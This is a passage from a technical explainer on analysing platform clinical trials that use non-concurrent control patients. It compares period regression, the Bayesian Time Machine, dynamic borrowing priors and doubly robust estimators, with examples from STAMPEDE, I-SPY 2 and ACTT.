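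Testing the assumption first is of limited help. The natural test checks whether arm 1's lead over control differs between the periods, and that difference is the same bracket that supplies the correction. With 100 patients per group and response rates near 50%, the bracket has a standard error of about 10 points. If the control group drifted by 10 points and arm 1 did not drift at all, a 5% test would detect the discrepancy only about 17% of the time. A commentary by Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022), *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls*, notes that trials usually lack the power to detect such differences. It concludes that the assumption of equal trends has to be justified mainly by knowledge of the disease and the treatments, and that concurrent controls can be more reliable where such knowledge is missing.

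The 2022 simulation paper is somewhat more favourable to the adjustment, especially in small trials, where the gain in precision may outweigh a modest bias. It still recommends reporting an analysis with only concurrent controls alongside any primary analysis that uses earlier controls.

### The same estimate from network meta-analysis

Marschner and Schou derived the same adjustment from network meta-analysis, which combines trials that compared different sets of treatments. If one trial compared A with B and another compared A with C, the analysis can compare B with C indirectly through A. Marschner and Schou treat each period of a platform trial as a separate trial.

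In the two-period example, arm 2 can be compared with control directly or indirectly. The direct comparison in period 2 gives a benefit of 4 points. The indirect comparison takes arm 1's lead over control in period 1, which is 14 points, and subtracts its lead over arm 2 in period 2, which is also 14 points, giving zero. Weighting the direct and indirect estimates by 0.75 and 0.25 gives 3 points, as the regression did. The results match because the indirect estimate is the arm 2 average minus the updated average of the earlier controls. In Marschner and Schou's simulations of a four-stage platform, the network analysis and the period-adjusted regression gave essentially the same results throughout.

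The 2022 commentary points out that both methods, and a Bayesian model called the Time Machine, use all the arms to estimate the drift and depend on equal trends. In network meta-analysis, unequal trends appear as inconsistency, a disagreement between direct and indirect evidence. The main advantage of the network version is that it reports the two kinds of evidence separately, so readers can see how much the non-randomised part affects the answer.

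Marschner and Schou illustrated this with STAMPEDE, the prostate cancer platform trial. They compared docetaxel and abiraterone, each given with standard hormone therapy. Among patients randomised between the two in 2012 and 2013, the hazard ratio for death with abiraterone relative to docetaxel was 1.16 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.65), slightly in favour of docetaxel. A hazard ratio compares death rates, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The published comparisons with hormone therapy alone suggest the opposite ranking. The hazard ratio was 0.63 for abiraterone and 0.78 for docetaxel, and dividing the first by the second gives about 0.81, in favour of abiraterone. But much of the evidence for docetaxel came from patients who enrolled between 2005 and 2011, before the trial offered abiraterone.

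When Marschner and Schou separated the earlier patients from the later ones, the direct and indirect evidence differed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.017). They could not establish the cause, but one possibility they raise is that the patients' underlying risk changed and that the size of a drug's benefit depends on that risk, which would violate the equal-trend assumption. The comparison shows that such conflicts can arise in a well-run platform, but not how often, because they chose it as an illustration.

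Among the large platform trials, STAMPEDE planned to base its primary analysis on concurrently randomised patients, while REMAP-CAP, the pneumonia platform, uses all its data and adjusts for time. Marschner and Schou recommend STAMPEDE's approach for primary analyses and would limit time-adjusted results to secondary ones.

### Other ways to model time

A larger platform has more arms and periods, and its arms may overlap only briefly. Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, simulated a platform with ten treatment arms of 250 patients each and varied the interval between new arms. The period model gave no benefit when all the arms started together, because there were no earlier controls. It also gave none when each arm opened only after the previous one had closed, because no treatment arm connected one period to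 the next. For the fifth arm, power was highest when a new arm joined after every 175 patients. Later arms generally benefited more because more controls had enrolled before them.

Krotka and colleagues also tried three alternatives to the period model. The first divides the trial into calendar intervals of fixed length, such as three months or 100 patients. Long intervals can increase power when the drift is gentle. In a simulated platform of 1,528 patients with a moderate and gradual trend, the type I error rate stayed close to its target until the intervals held more than about 400 patients. When outcomes jumped each time an arm joined, the error rate stayed close to its target only with intervals of fewer than 50 patients. Intervals that include the opening of a new arm mix patients randomised in different ratios, which produces the same bias as a changing allocation ratio in a two-arm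 trial. If arms can join and leave only at the boundaries between intervals, the error rate is correct again, but the advantage in power disappears.

The second alternative treats the period effects as random draws from a distribution centred on zero. This stabilises the estimates by shrinking them towards zero, a common technique, but here it also shrinks the correction for drift and so leaves part of the bias in place. These models kept the intended error rate only when there was no drift. Moderate drift tended to be a bigger problem than strong drift, because the model shrinks a large, obvious trend less.

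Krotka and colleagues then tried a compromise for unequal trends, a model that keeps ordinary period effects but lets each of the other arms deviate from the common trend by a random amount. When trends differed, it produced fewer false positives than the period model, but still too many. It did about as well as the period model when trends were equal.

The third alternative is a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces joined end to end. A spline can follow the drift across a boundary between periods, so it doesn't need overlapping treatment arms. With no overlap, it gained about 3 percentage points of power over the concurrent comparison. Its error rate was correct under smooth trends but not when outcomes jumped suddenly. Krotka and colleagues concluded that the period model is the most robust choice if the arms share a trend of unknown shape.

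They also applied the methods to real data from a trial of the drug tilavonemab in progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare and fatal brain disease. To imitate a platform trial, they removed the patients who had joined the higher-dose arm before June 2018, which left 315 patients. They used the severity score recorded before treatment began as the outcome. The drug could not have affected that score, so the true difference between the arms is zero. Patients who enrolled later had milder disease, so the scores trended downward over time (p = 0.032).

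| Analysis of the higher-dose arm | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All controls pooled | −1.70 | 1.77 |
| Concurrent controls only | −0.41 | 2.03 |
| Period model | −0.01 | 1.90 |
| Calendar intervals of 90 days | −0.07 | 1.90 |
| Random interval effects, independent | −0.90 | 1.83 |
| Random interval effects, correlated over time | −0.97 | 1.82 |
| Spline, joined at the period boundary | 0.18 | 1.89 |
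| Spline, joined every 90 days | 0.62 | 1.88 |

Pooling gave the estimate furthest from zero, in the direction expected from the trend, and the random-effects models removed only part of the error. But the period model's near-perfect result was due in large part to luck. With a standard error of 1.9 points, an estimate one or two points away would have been unremarkable, and none of the eight estimates differed significantly from zero. The standard errors are more informative than the estimates. The period model's is about 7% smaller than that of the concurrent comparison, close to the gain in the simple example with equal groups.

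The drift in this trial might not have mattered in practice. The trial's actual outcome was the change in each patient's score over 52 weeks, and Krotka and colleagues found no substantial drift in that change.

### When an interim analysis decides whether arm 1 continues

In many platform trials, researchers analyze an arm's results partway through and close the arm early if it looks ineffective (futility) or has already been shown to work (efficacy). *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig, 2025) shows that such an interim analysis of arm 1 can bias the estimate for arm 2 even if nothing drifts.

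They consider a trial that examines arm 1 when arm 2 opens. If arm 1 closes, it has no patients in period 2 from whom to estimate the drift, so r is zero and the analysis uses only concurrent controls. If arm 1 continues, the analysis also uses the earlier controls. Whether arm 1 closes depends on how it compared with those earlier controls. Under a futility rule, the analysis uses them mainly when arm 1 did well against them, which is more likely when they did worse than expected by chance. Their average is then too low relative to arm 1's, which makes arm 2 look better than it is.

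Suppose arm 1, like arm 2, has no effect, response rates are near 50% and each group has 100 patients. The trial keeps arm 1 open if it is ahead of the control group at all, which happens half the time. When arm 1 continues, its lead in period 1 averages 5.6 points by luck alone, and its expected lead in period 2 is zero. The estimate for arm 2 includes a quarter of the difference between these two leads, so it is 1.4 points too high on average. This is a form of regression to the mean, because the trial selected arm 1 for a good first result. Averaged over all trials, including those that close arm 1, the bias is 0.7 points.

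In general, when arm 1 continues, the bias equals r times the amount that selection adds to arm 1's first-period lead. An efficacy rule reverses the sign of the bias, because an arm continues only if its early lead was not too large. If a trial uses both rules, the two biases partly offset each other.

Krotka and colleagues' correction subtracts an estimate of this bias whenever arm 1 continues. Calculating the bias requires arm 1's true effect, and the obvious estimate of that effect includes the period 1 results that determined whether the arm would continue. In 100,000 simulated trials per scenario, corrections that used period 1 data in the ordinary way left considerable bias. Two other corrections removed nearly all of it. One estimated arm 1's effect from period 2 alone, and the other used both periods with an estimator designed to account for the selection. A test based on the two-period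 estimator kept the type I error rate at its target in every scenario they examined, with or without drift.

The corrected analysis still had more power than the concurrent comparison, but the gain was notably smaller than in a trial without an interim analysis. Like the original regression, the corrected analysis depends on equal trends. Krotka and colleagues chose an extreme case by placing the interim analysis exactly where arm 2 joins. If the interim analysis comes later, arm 1 has already contributed some patients to period 2, so the earlier controls keep some weight whether or not arm 1 closes. With more arms, the estimate for an arm that joins late can depend on several earlier decisions. No simple formula for the bias exists in that case, so investigators may have to estimate it by simulation.

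## Borrowing from earlier controls with Bayesian models

The period model treats the drift in each period as a separate unknown, so earlier controls help only when another treatment arm was open in both periods. Analysts can get more from those controls by making further assumptions, for example that conditions change gradually, or that earlier controls deserve more weight the more closely they resemble later ones. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst can build such assumptions into a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown is before the trial, and then use the data to update it to a posterior distribution.

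### Smoothing the trend

Saville, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *The Bayesian Time Machine*, divide a trial into short intervals of equal length, called buckets, and count them backwards from the most recent. For a yes-or-no outcome, their model is

log-odds of response = γ + θ(arm) + α(bucket),

where γ is the level for controls in the latest bucket, θ is the effect of the patient's treatment and α is the drift relative to the latest bucket. The model can also include patient characteristics. As in the period model, each bucket has one α for all arms, so the equal-trend assumption remains. The new part is the prior for the drift:

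- α₁ = 0
- α₂ ~ N(0, 1/τ)
- αₜ ~ N(2αₜ₋₁ − αₜ₋₂, 1/τ) for every earlier bucket

Under the last line, the drift is most likely to continue in a straight line. If α is 0 in the latest bucket and −0.1 in the one before, the prior for the next one back is centred on −0.2. The precision τ controls how closely the drift follows that line. When τ is very large, every α stays near zero and the analysis amounts to pooling. When τ is close to zero, neighbouring buckets barely affect each other, and the model resembles a regression with a separate step for each bucket. Saville and colleagues give τ its own prior, so the data help determine the amount of smoothing.

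The uncertainty also grows with distance in time. For a given τ, the prior standard deviation of α is 2.2 times as large in the third bucket as in the second, and 17 times as large in the tenth. Older controls therefore get less weight unless data from other arms help estimate how much conditions have changed.

Saville (2023), in a talk also titled *The Bayesian Time Machine*, described the simulations behind the method. Each trial had ten intervals of 100 patients. The control response rate started at 50%, then stayed constant, rose in a straight line, or rose and fell again. When no arm closed, the fifth and last treatment arm opened in the seventh interval and enrolled 68 patients, with 68 concurrent controls and 198 earlier ones. If there is no drift, the standard formula gives 50% power to detect a treatment that doubles the odds of response using concurrent controls alone, and 68% with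 all controls pooled.

Over 10,000 simulated trials per scenario, the concurrent comparison was again unbiased but imprecise, and pooling again had the most power when there was no drift. When response rates rose steadily, pooling had more than twice the mean squared error of the Time Machine. Pooling did well when response rates rose and then fell, probably because early and late controls then had similar average outcomes. The Time Machine and a regression with a separate effect for each interval performed between these two methods, and the Time Machine had the smaller mean squared error. Saville and colleagues reported that the Time Machine improved both power and mean squared error by about 20% over concurrent controls, at the risk of small bias and a slightly raised type I error rate.

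### What earlier controls added in real trials

The method takes its name and mathematics from a model for comparing athletes of different eras. Berry Consultants' *The Role of the Time Machine in Adaptive Platform Trials* (2025) uses the example of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Hank Aaron, who never played at the same time but are linked by a chain of players with overlapping careers. Overlapping treatment arms can link a platform trial's early and late patients in the same way.

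In September 2013, during the breast cancer platform trial I-SPY 2, US regulators approved the drug pertuzumab for tumours with high levels of the protein HER2. The trial's control treatment for those tumours lacked pertuzumab, so the investigators closed that part of the control group in early 2014. An arm containing pertuzumab was already open but had only six patients. The investigators wanted to keep using results from the old control group, so they built a "time machine", a Bayesian model that allows for changes in patients' outlook over time.

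*Ganitumab and metformin plus standard neoadjuvant therapy in stage 2/3 breast cancer* (Yee, Isaacs and colleagues, 2021) describes the model and applies it to one of the trial's early arms. The study compared 106 patients given the antibody ganitumab, the diabetes drug metformin and chemotherapy with 128 controls given chemotherapy alone. The arm opened in July 2012, but the controls dated back to March 2010. The outcome was whether all invasive cancer had disappeared from the breast and nearby lymph nodes by the time of surgery.

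The model divided time into 90-day buckets, with separate trends for HER2-positive and HER2-negative tumours. It set the drift to zero for the most recent year, so controls from that year counted in full. This leaves any drift within the year unadjusted, which could matter because I-SPY 2 keeps changing its allocation ratios. For the first bucket before that year, the prior standard deviation of the drift was only 0.03 on the log-odds scale, or about half a percentage point at a response rate of 20%. The prior allowed larger differences for older buckets because changes accumulate from one bucket to the next.

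The estimated response rate was 22% with ganitumab and 16% in the control group, with an 89% probability that ganitumab was better. To move on to a larger trial, an arm needed an 85% predicted chance of success in that trial for at least one group of patients. Ganitumab's highest was 51%, well short of that threshold. Yee and colleagues don't report an estimate that excludes the earlier controls. The interval around the control rate, from 10% to 23%, is about as narrow as 128 patients would give with no discount. This suggests the model discounted the earlier controls only lightly, though information from other arms may also have narrowed the interval.

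The earlier data added much less in PRINCIPLE, a platform trial of COVID-19 treatments for people outside hospital. Patients given inhaled budesonide recovered in a median of 12 days, compared with 15 under usual care. The planned analysis included a Time Machine, but Saville reported that earlier controls didn't help because the drift was too uncertain and the overlapping groups were too small. The model estimates drift from the trial's own data, so earlier controls add little when those data are sparse.

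According to *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, the pneumonia platform REMAP-CAP adjusts for time in 13-week blocks. *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients* describes its approach as first-order smoothing, which pulls the effects of neighbouring blocks towards each other instead of towards a straight line.

### Discounting controls that look different

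A second family of methods gives earlier controls more weight when they agree with the concurrent ones, without modeling a trend. Statisticians call this dynamic borrowing, and developed much of it for controls from earlier studies.

The simplest way to borrow from earlier controls is test-then-pool. The analyst tests whether the earlier and concurrent controls differ, pools them if the difference is not significant, and otherwise discards the earlier ones. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* evaluates a version that uses Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions.

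Suppose we test the useless drug from the earlier examples. Of the controls, 40 of 100 earlier patients and 50 of 100 concurrent patients respond. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the analyst pools the two control groups. The drug then appears five percentage points better than control, as it would if the analyst had pooled them without testing.

The next table shows average results with 100 patients per group, response rates near 50% and the difference between controls tested at the 5% significance level. The figures come from a normal approximation and assume that outcomes improve over time.

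| True drift | Chance of pooling | Average bias | Type I error, test-then-pool | Type I error, always pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 points | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 5 points | 89% | 1.6 points | 5.5% | 6% |
| 10 points | 71% | 2.3 points | 9% | 13% |
| 15 points | 44% | 1.9 points | 10% | 23% |
| 20 points | 19% | 1.0 point | 8% | 37% |
| 30 points | 1% | 0.1 points | 3% | 69% |

The method performs worst when drift is moderate. The test usually misses a 5-point drift, but a drift that small has little effect on the result. It nearly always detects a 30-point drift. Between these sizes, the analyst often pools controls that differ enough to distort the result. In a larger trial, with 1,000 patients per group, the error rate still peaks at about 10%, but at a smaller drift of around 5 points.

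Other methods can give earlier controls partial weight instead of including or excluding them entirely. A power prior counts each earlier patient as a fraction of a patient. *An Adaptive Information Borrowing Platform Design for Testing Drug Candidates of COVID-19* tried a fixed fraction of one half. In the example, the 40 responses among 100 earlier controls would count as 20 among 50, and the combined control rate would be 70 out of 150, or 46.7%. This reduces the error from 5 percentage points to 3.3. A modified power prior estimates the fraction from the data.

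A commensurate prior centres the concurrent control rate on the earlier one and estimates how far apart the two may be. A meta-analytic prior treats the control averages of past periods as draws from a common distribution and uses the spread among them to predict the next one. The robust version mixes this prediction with a vague prior. If the concurrent controls differ greatly from the prediction, the vague prior gets more weight and the earlier controls lose most of their influence.

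All of these methods rely on comparing two groups of controls, and when the groups are small, that comparison cannot reliably detect moderate drift. In the simulations in *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes*, simple pooling had a type I error rate between 7.2% and 42.2% when the studies differed, against a target of 5%. One form of the modified power prior, which discounts the earlier controls gradually, kept the rate between 7.8% and 10.4% when the differences were moderate or large, much better than pooling but still up to about double the target.

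### The two families compared

Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls*, tested both families on the same simulated trials, with a target error rate of 2.5%. In one design, three treatment arms of 250 patients open one after another, each 250 patients after the last, and outcomes jump by 0.15 standard deviations with each new arm. For the third arm, standard formulas give these values:

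| Analysis | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent controls only | 2.5% | 80% |
| Period regression | 2.5% | 83% |
| All controls pooled | 28% | over 99% |

In the simulations of designs like this one, the robust meta-analytic prior raised the error rate slightly above the target, and the excess grew with the number of earlier controls. The prior does not use the other treatment arms or the order of the periods, so it cannot detect a trend.

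The Time Machine's results depended on its prior. Bofill Roig and colleagues used buckets of 25 patients and varied the expected change between consecutive buckets. When they set it to one standard deviation, far more than the true drift, the model smoothed very little, kept the intended error rate, and performed much like the period regression. When they set it to 0.01 standard deviations, the model had more power than the regression, but it produced too many false positives when outcomes improved strongly and too few when they worsened strongly. So most of the Time Machine's advantage over the regression came from the same assumption of smooth change that raised its error rate when outcomes jumped.

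The two models also differed when each arm opened only after the previous one had closed. The period regression cannot use earlier controls in that case, but a Time Machine with a strong smoothing prior still does, because it can extend the trend across the gap. Its use of those controls then depends entirely on the assumption that the trend is smooth. Irregular openings also raised the Time Machine's error rate, even with the cautious prior. When two arms opened together, outcomes jumped by twice as much.

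When drift differed between arms, neither model kept the error rate at the intended level. The problem was worse when two of the earlier arms shared the same deviation from the control group. In a trial with ten arms whose trends varied randomly around the control group's, the deviations largely averaged out. The regression and the cautious Time Machine then kept the intended rate, but the meta-analytic prior and the Time Machine with stronger smoothing did not.

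### A continuous curve instead of buckets

*Robust and Data-Adaptive Integration of Nonconcurrent Data in Platform Trials* does away with buckets and models the average outcome as a smooth curve over enrolment time. The prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The analyst chooses how the correlation between two points on the curve falls as they move apart in time. With the rule used in the simulations, the correlation for a gap g is

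exp(−g² / 2h²),

where h is a length scale estimated from the data. At a gap of h the correlation is 0.61, and at three times h it is only 0.01. A control patient who enrolled just before the new arm opened can therefore contribute a lot, while one from years earlier may contribute almost nothing.

The simpler version fits a separate curve to each arm. The other fits one baseline curve to both arms and a second curve for the treatment effect, which may vary over time. Both then average the effect only over dates when a patient could have received either treatment. The researchers prove that, with the model's settings held fixed, adding earlier controls cannot increase the posterior variance. They also prove that an upper limit on the bias does not rise, but this does not rule out an increase in the bias itself.

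The method was tested on 1,000 simulated trials of 200 patients each. The new treatment was added after 60% of the patients had enrolled, and its true effect was 3.58. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true effect.

| Analysis | Bias | Standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent controls, difference in averages | 0.02 | 0.43 | 94.5% |
| Concurrent controls, shared-curve model | 0.12 | 0.43 | 94.6% |
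| All controls, shared-curve model | 0.22 | 0.36 | 94.4% |
| All controls, separate-curve model | 0.19 | 0.37 | 94.4% |
| All controls, regression on enrolment window | 0.26 | 0.34 | 90.0% |

Earlier controls made the shared-curve estimates less variable but nearly doubled their bias. The estimates' root mean squared error, which combines variability and bias, was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the plain concurrent comparison. Accuracy therefore improved by about 4%, much less than the percentage fall in standard deviation.

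Unequal trends between the arms account for nearly all of the regression's bias in this simulation. The control group improved by about 0.72 between the two windows, while the other early arm did not change. The formula for unequal trends, r × (d₀ − d₁), gives a bias of about 0.25, compared with the 0.26 observed. The researchers attribute the bias to a trend too curved for a single step to capture, but a step model is unbiased for a trend of any shape if all arms share it. The simulation therefore shows that the new method performs better when the arms drift differently, but it provides little evidence about curved trends.

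The method mainly assumes that outcomes change smoothly. In another scenario, the control average jumped by 3 just as the new arm opened. Coverage fell to 90.2% with separate curves and 82.8% with a shared baseline. It fell to 0.4% for the regression, again because the other early arm did not jump. The Time Machine did poorly throughout, and in the main scenario its intervals were more than ten times as wide as those of the other methods. The researchers ran it with a software package's default priors, so this mostly shows how badly it can perform when nobody adapts the priors to the trial.

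They also built an artificial platform trial from SURMOUNT-1, a trial of the obesity drug tirzepatide. They compared 61 patients on the 10 mg dose with 57 concurrent and 231 earlier patients on placebo. With only the concurrent controls, the drug's estimated effect on body weight was −18.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4. With the earlier controls added, both Gaussian-process models gave an estimate of −18.8, with a standard error of about 2.2. Placebo outcomes showed no meaningful trend over time, so this example tests the gain in precision but not the protection against drift.

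### Average error or false positives

Supporters of these methods judge them by how close the estimates come to the truth on average. By that standard, a little bias is acceptable if it removes more random error. Saville asked in his talk, "Why do we insist on simple 'unbiased' analyses?" His firm, Berry Consultants, which designs such trials, says a time machine can be equivalent to enrolling 20% to 50% more patients when arms overlap enough and treatment effects stay constant. Researchers could use that gain to put fewer people on placebo or reach a decision sooner.

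*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* argues more generally for choosing designs by the expected loss from wrong decisions. If approving a useless drug is K times as bad as missing a good one, the best rule is to approve only when the probability that the drug is useless is below 1/(1 + K), which is 5% when K = 19. The acceptable risk of a false positive then depends on the disease and the alternatives, instead of being the same for every trial.

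Critics want a limit on false positives that holds for any amount of drift. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, argue that under strict control of the type I error rate, outside data typically cannot increase power. The test-then-pool example shows why. With no drift and a true benefit of 20 points, the method has 89% power, compared with 81% for concurrent controls alone. But to keep the error rate at or below 2.5% for every possible drift, the analyst would have to require a difference of about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. Power would then fall to about 66%, which is worse than ignoring the earlier controls. The period regression avoids this result only by assuming in advance that trends are equal.

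In their 2022 commentary, Bofill Roig and colleagues add that the Time Machine's trend estimate is valid only if the amount of smoothing is right. Investigators have to choose the prior before they know what the drift will look like, and the simulations show how much the results depend on that choice. A false positive also does more harm in some trials than in others. I-SPY 2 selects drugs for further testing, so a later trial can correct its mistakes, while a mistake in the final trial before approval affects patients directly.

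Berry Consultants also recommend reporting a second analysis that uses only concurrent controls. They advise sponsors to choose allocation ratios that give this analysis reasonable power, which means using part of the platform's savings to add concurrent controls.

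## What a time-adjusted comparison estimates, and what regulators accept

The period regression and the Time Machine both assume that a treatment's advantage over control stays the same throughout the trial. If the advantage changes, perhaps because a new virus variant makes a drug less useful, the trial has no single effect to estimate. The investigators then have to decide which patients' average effect they want, and that decision is part of the estimand, the exact quantity they are trying to estimate.

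### Four populations and their answers

*Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues, 2026) compares the main choices in a platform trial with three periods. Control patients enrol throughout, arm 1 is open in periods 1 and 2, and arm 2 is open in periods 2 and 3. In one simulation, each period has 100 patients, split equally among the open arms. Arm 1 improves the outcome by 1 unit in period 1 and by 4 units in period 2.

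The average effect of arm 1 is w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 4, where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the chosen population who enrolled in each period.

| Population | Who belongs to it | w₁ | w₂ | Effect of arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrently eligible | Everyone the trial could have assigned to arm 1, whatever they received | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Actually assigned | Eligible patients who received arm 1 or control | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
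| Latest period | Eligible patients from the last period in which arm 1 was open | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Entire trial | Everyone who enrolled before arm 1 closed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The actually assigned population includes 100 patients from period 1 but only 67 from period 2, because the other 33 went to arm 2. It therefore gives less weight to period 2, when arm 1 worked best. Adding arm 2 has changed the average effect of arm 1, even though arm 1 works as well as it would have without arm 2.

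An analyst can get any of these answers from the same data by calculating the difference between arm 1 and control within each period, then averaging those differences using the chosen weights. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the estimates averaged 2.50, 2.20 and 4.00 for the first three populations.

The period regression gave about 2.20 regardless of the target population, because least squares sets the weights. A period with n₁ treated and n₀ control patients gets a weight proportional to n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀), which gives more weight to periods in which the difference is estimated more precisely. These weights match the actually assigned population in this example only because the ratio of arm 1 to control stayed at 1:1. Bofill Roig and colleagues also examined a design with 380 control patients and 20 on arm 1 in period 1, followed by 200 patients split equally among three arms in period 2. If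 the effect of arm 1 again rose from 1 to 4, the regression would give about 2.9, while the correct values would be 2.0 for the eligible population and 1.75 for the actually assigned one.

A changing effect in one arm can also distort the estimate for another. In the simulation with equal groups, arm 2 had a constant effect of 2, but the period regression with earlier controls estimated it at 1.61 on average because the model's drift term included part of arm 1's growing benefit. This is the bias from unequal trends, and its formula predicts almost the same figure.

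With yes-or-no outcomes, the average benefit can differ between populations even when the odds ratio is constant. In one example, arm 2 multiplies the odds of response by 3.3 in both of its periods, while the control response rate rises from 73% to 88%. The treatment raises the response rate by 17 points in the earlier period but by only 8 points in the later one, when fewer patients are left to benefit. The average benefit is 13.4 points for the eligible population, 12.5 for the population actually assigned, and 8.0 for the latest period.

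### Choosing a population

Investigators who want to guide how the next patients are treated may prefer to analyse only the latest period, but discarding the earlier data reduces precision. When all the effects were constant, an analysis of arm 2's last period alone had a variance of 0.040, compared with 0.024 for both its periods. The latest period may also be a poor guide to the future, because a trial can't enrol future patients the way it can enrol patients of every age and severity.

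Qian and colleagues, who proposed the concurrently eligible population, favour it because it does not depend on the allocation ratio. However, it can greatly increase the variance of the estimate. In an extreme simulated design, period 2 had 1,800 patients, of whom only 18 were on arm 1 and 18 on control. Using the eligible population gives this period 90% of the weight, although the period contains little information about arm 1. The variance was about five times as high as for the actually assigned population.

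Using the entire-trial population creates a different problem for an arm that joins late, because no patient received it in the earlier periods and the analyst has to assume what its effect would have been then. Suppose arm 2 joins in period 2 of a three-period trial and has an effect of 2 in both periods 2 and 3. If the periods are the same size, its average effect over the whole trial is (x + 2 + 2)/3, where x is the effect it would have had in period 1. The average is 2 if x is 2, but 1 if x is −1.

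### The assumptions behind earlier controls

Santacatterina, Macchiavelli Girón and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and estimation of causal effects using non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, set out exactly what an analyst must assume to use earlier controls. Their preferred estimand is the average effect among concurrently eligible patients. Randomisation supplies what the analyst needs to estimate this effect from concurrent patients. Going beyond them takes up to two further assumptions, here in paraphrase:

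- **Pooling the controls.** Among control patients with the same entry date and recorded characteristics, the average outcome is the same whether or not the new treatment was available to them.
- **Extrapolating the treatment.** The average outcome on the new treatment, for a given entry date and given characteristics, is also the same whether or not the treatment was available.

The first assumption allows earlier controls to help predict how concurrent patients would have fared on control. The data can provide some evidence about it, because it concerns only control patients, whose outcomes the trial observed. The second assumption would extend the treatment effect to periods when the treatment was unavailable. The data can't test it, because nobody received the treatment then, and enrolling more patients later wouldn't help. A drug that works against this year's virus might have failed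 against last year's, and the trial's results would be the same either way.

The pooling assumption supports the use of earlier controls less than it appears to. If an arm opens everywhere on one date, every control patient who enrols after that date is concurrent, so the assumption holds automatically for those dates because they have no non-concurrent patients. As D'Alessandro and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper on survival analysis, using the earlier controls takes another assumption, about how outcomes on one date relate to outcomes on another. The common step in the period regression and the smooth curve in the Time Machine are both assumptions of this kind, so in that case any test of pooling tests the model for drift.

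Pooling relies on a substantive assumption when the arm is available to only some of the patients who enrol on the same date, for example because some hospitals open it earlier. If those hospitals also provide better care, their control patients may do better for reasons that the recorded characteristics don't capture.

### Why a robust method gains little from earlier controls

Both papers recommend a doubly robust estimator, which combines a regression with the assignment probabilities fixed by the trial's design. The regression predicts how each concurrently eligible patient would do on control. The analyst then compares the predictions for the concurrent controls with their actual outcomes and corrects the estimate by the average error. If the regression predicts an average recovery time of 12 days for everyone, but the concurrent controls take 12.5 days on average, the corrected estimate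 is 12.5 days. Because those controls were assigned at random, the correction works even if the regression is wrong.

It also removes most of what the earlier controls could contribute. They can change the predictions, but the correction re-centers the estimate on the concurrent controls. In the extreme case, the regression predicts the same value for everyone, so the prediction cancels out and only the concurrent average remains. Patient characteristics that predict the outcome, such as age and severity, still improve precision because they account for chance differences between the groups.

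Santacatterina and colleagues show that if the arm opens on a fixed date, earlier controls do not make this estimator more precise in large samples. The period regression does gain precision from them, but only because it assumes equal trends. An analyst unwilling to make such an assumption has to gain precision another way, most obviously from better data on the patients.

### The COVID-19 trial with and without earlier controls

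Both papers apply their methods to the first two stages of ACTT. The second stage compared remdesivir plus baricitinib, an anti-inflammatory drug, with remdesivir alone, so patients who received remdesivir in the first stage could serve as earlier controls.

Santacatterina and colleagues estimated the difference in average days to recovery. D'Alessandro and colleagues used survival analysis, which analyses the time until an event and can include patients whose follow-up ends before they recover. They extended the pooling assumption to the chance of recovering on each day among patients who had not yet recovered. The table gives their 28-day recovery ratio, where values above 1 favour the combination. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

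| Analysis | Difference in days to recovery | 28-day recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison, concurrent controls | −1.33 (−2.47 to −0.19) | 1.12 (1.00 to 1.24) |
| Regression, concurrent controls | −1.29 (−2.21 to −0.37) | 1.13 (1.01 to 1.23) |
| Regression, all controls | −0.75 (−1.63 to 0.13) | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.20) |
| Doubly robust, concurrent controls | −1.30 (−2.22 to −0.38) | 1.12 (1.02 to 1.22) |
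| Doubly robust, all controls | −1.30 (−2.22 to −0.38) | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) |

For days to recovery, adjusting for patient characteristics and entry date reduced the standard error from 0.58 to 0.47. Adding the earlier controls to the regression lowered the standard error only slightly further, to 0.45, but cut the estimated benefit by more than half a day and made the result non-significant. A test of whether the regression could safely pool the two sets of controls rejected pooling (p ≤ 0.001).

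The estimate moved in a surprising direction. Remdesivir patients had fared worse in the first stage than in the second, so pooling the stages without adjustment should have exaggerated baricitinib's benefit. The regression probably overcorrected for the change between the stages. A standard regression that estimated the effect in the entire trial population gave an even smaller benefit, 0.46 days, with a standard error of 0.52.

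The survival results are less clear-cut. The doubly robust estimator gained nearly all its precision from patient data, with a standard error of 0.051 without the earlier controls and 0.050 with them. The earlier controls did make the survival regression more precise, lowering its standard error from 0.057 to 0.047, and its estimate barely moved. This time the doubly robust estimate shifted more, from 1.12 to 1.08, although in theory the two versions should agree closely in large samples. That shift is smaller than one standard error. Only one of the four pairs of estimates moved far, so the reanalysis supports collecting good patient data more clearly than it shows harm from earlier controls.

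### Patients who enrol together but face different options

Adjusting for time cannot correct for differences between patients who enrol at the same time. Marschner and Schou (2024) point out in *Analysis of Nonconcurrent Controls in Adaptive Platform Trials* that a platform may run more than one randomised design at once, for example because a hospital offers only some of the drugs or a drug is unsafe for certain patients.

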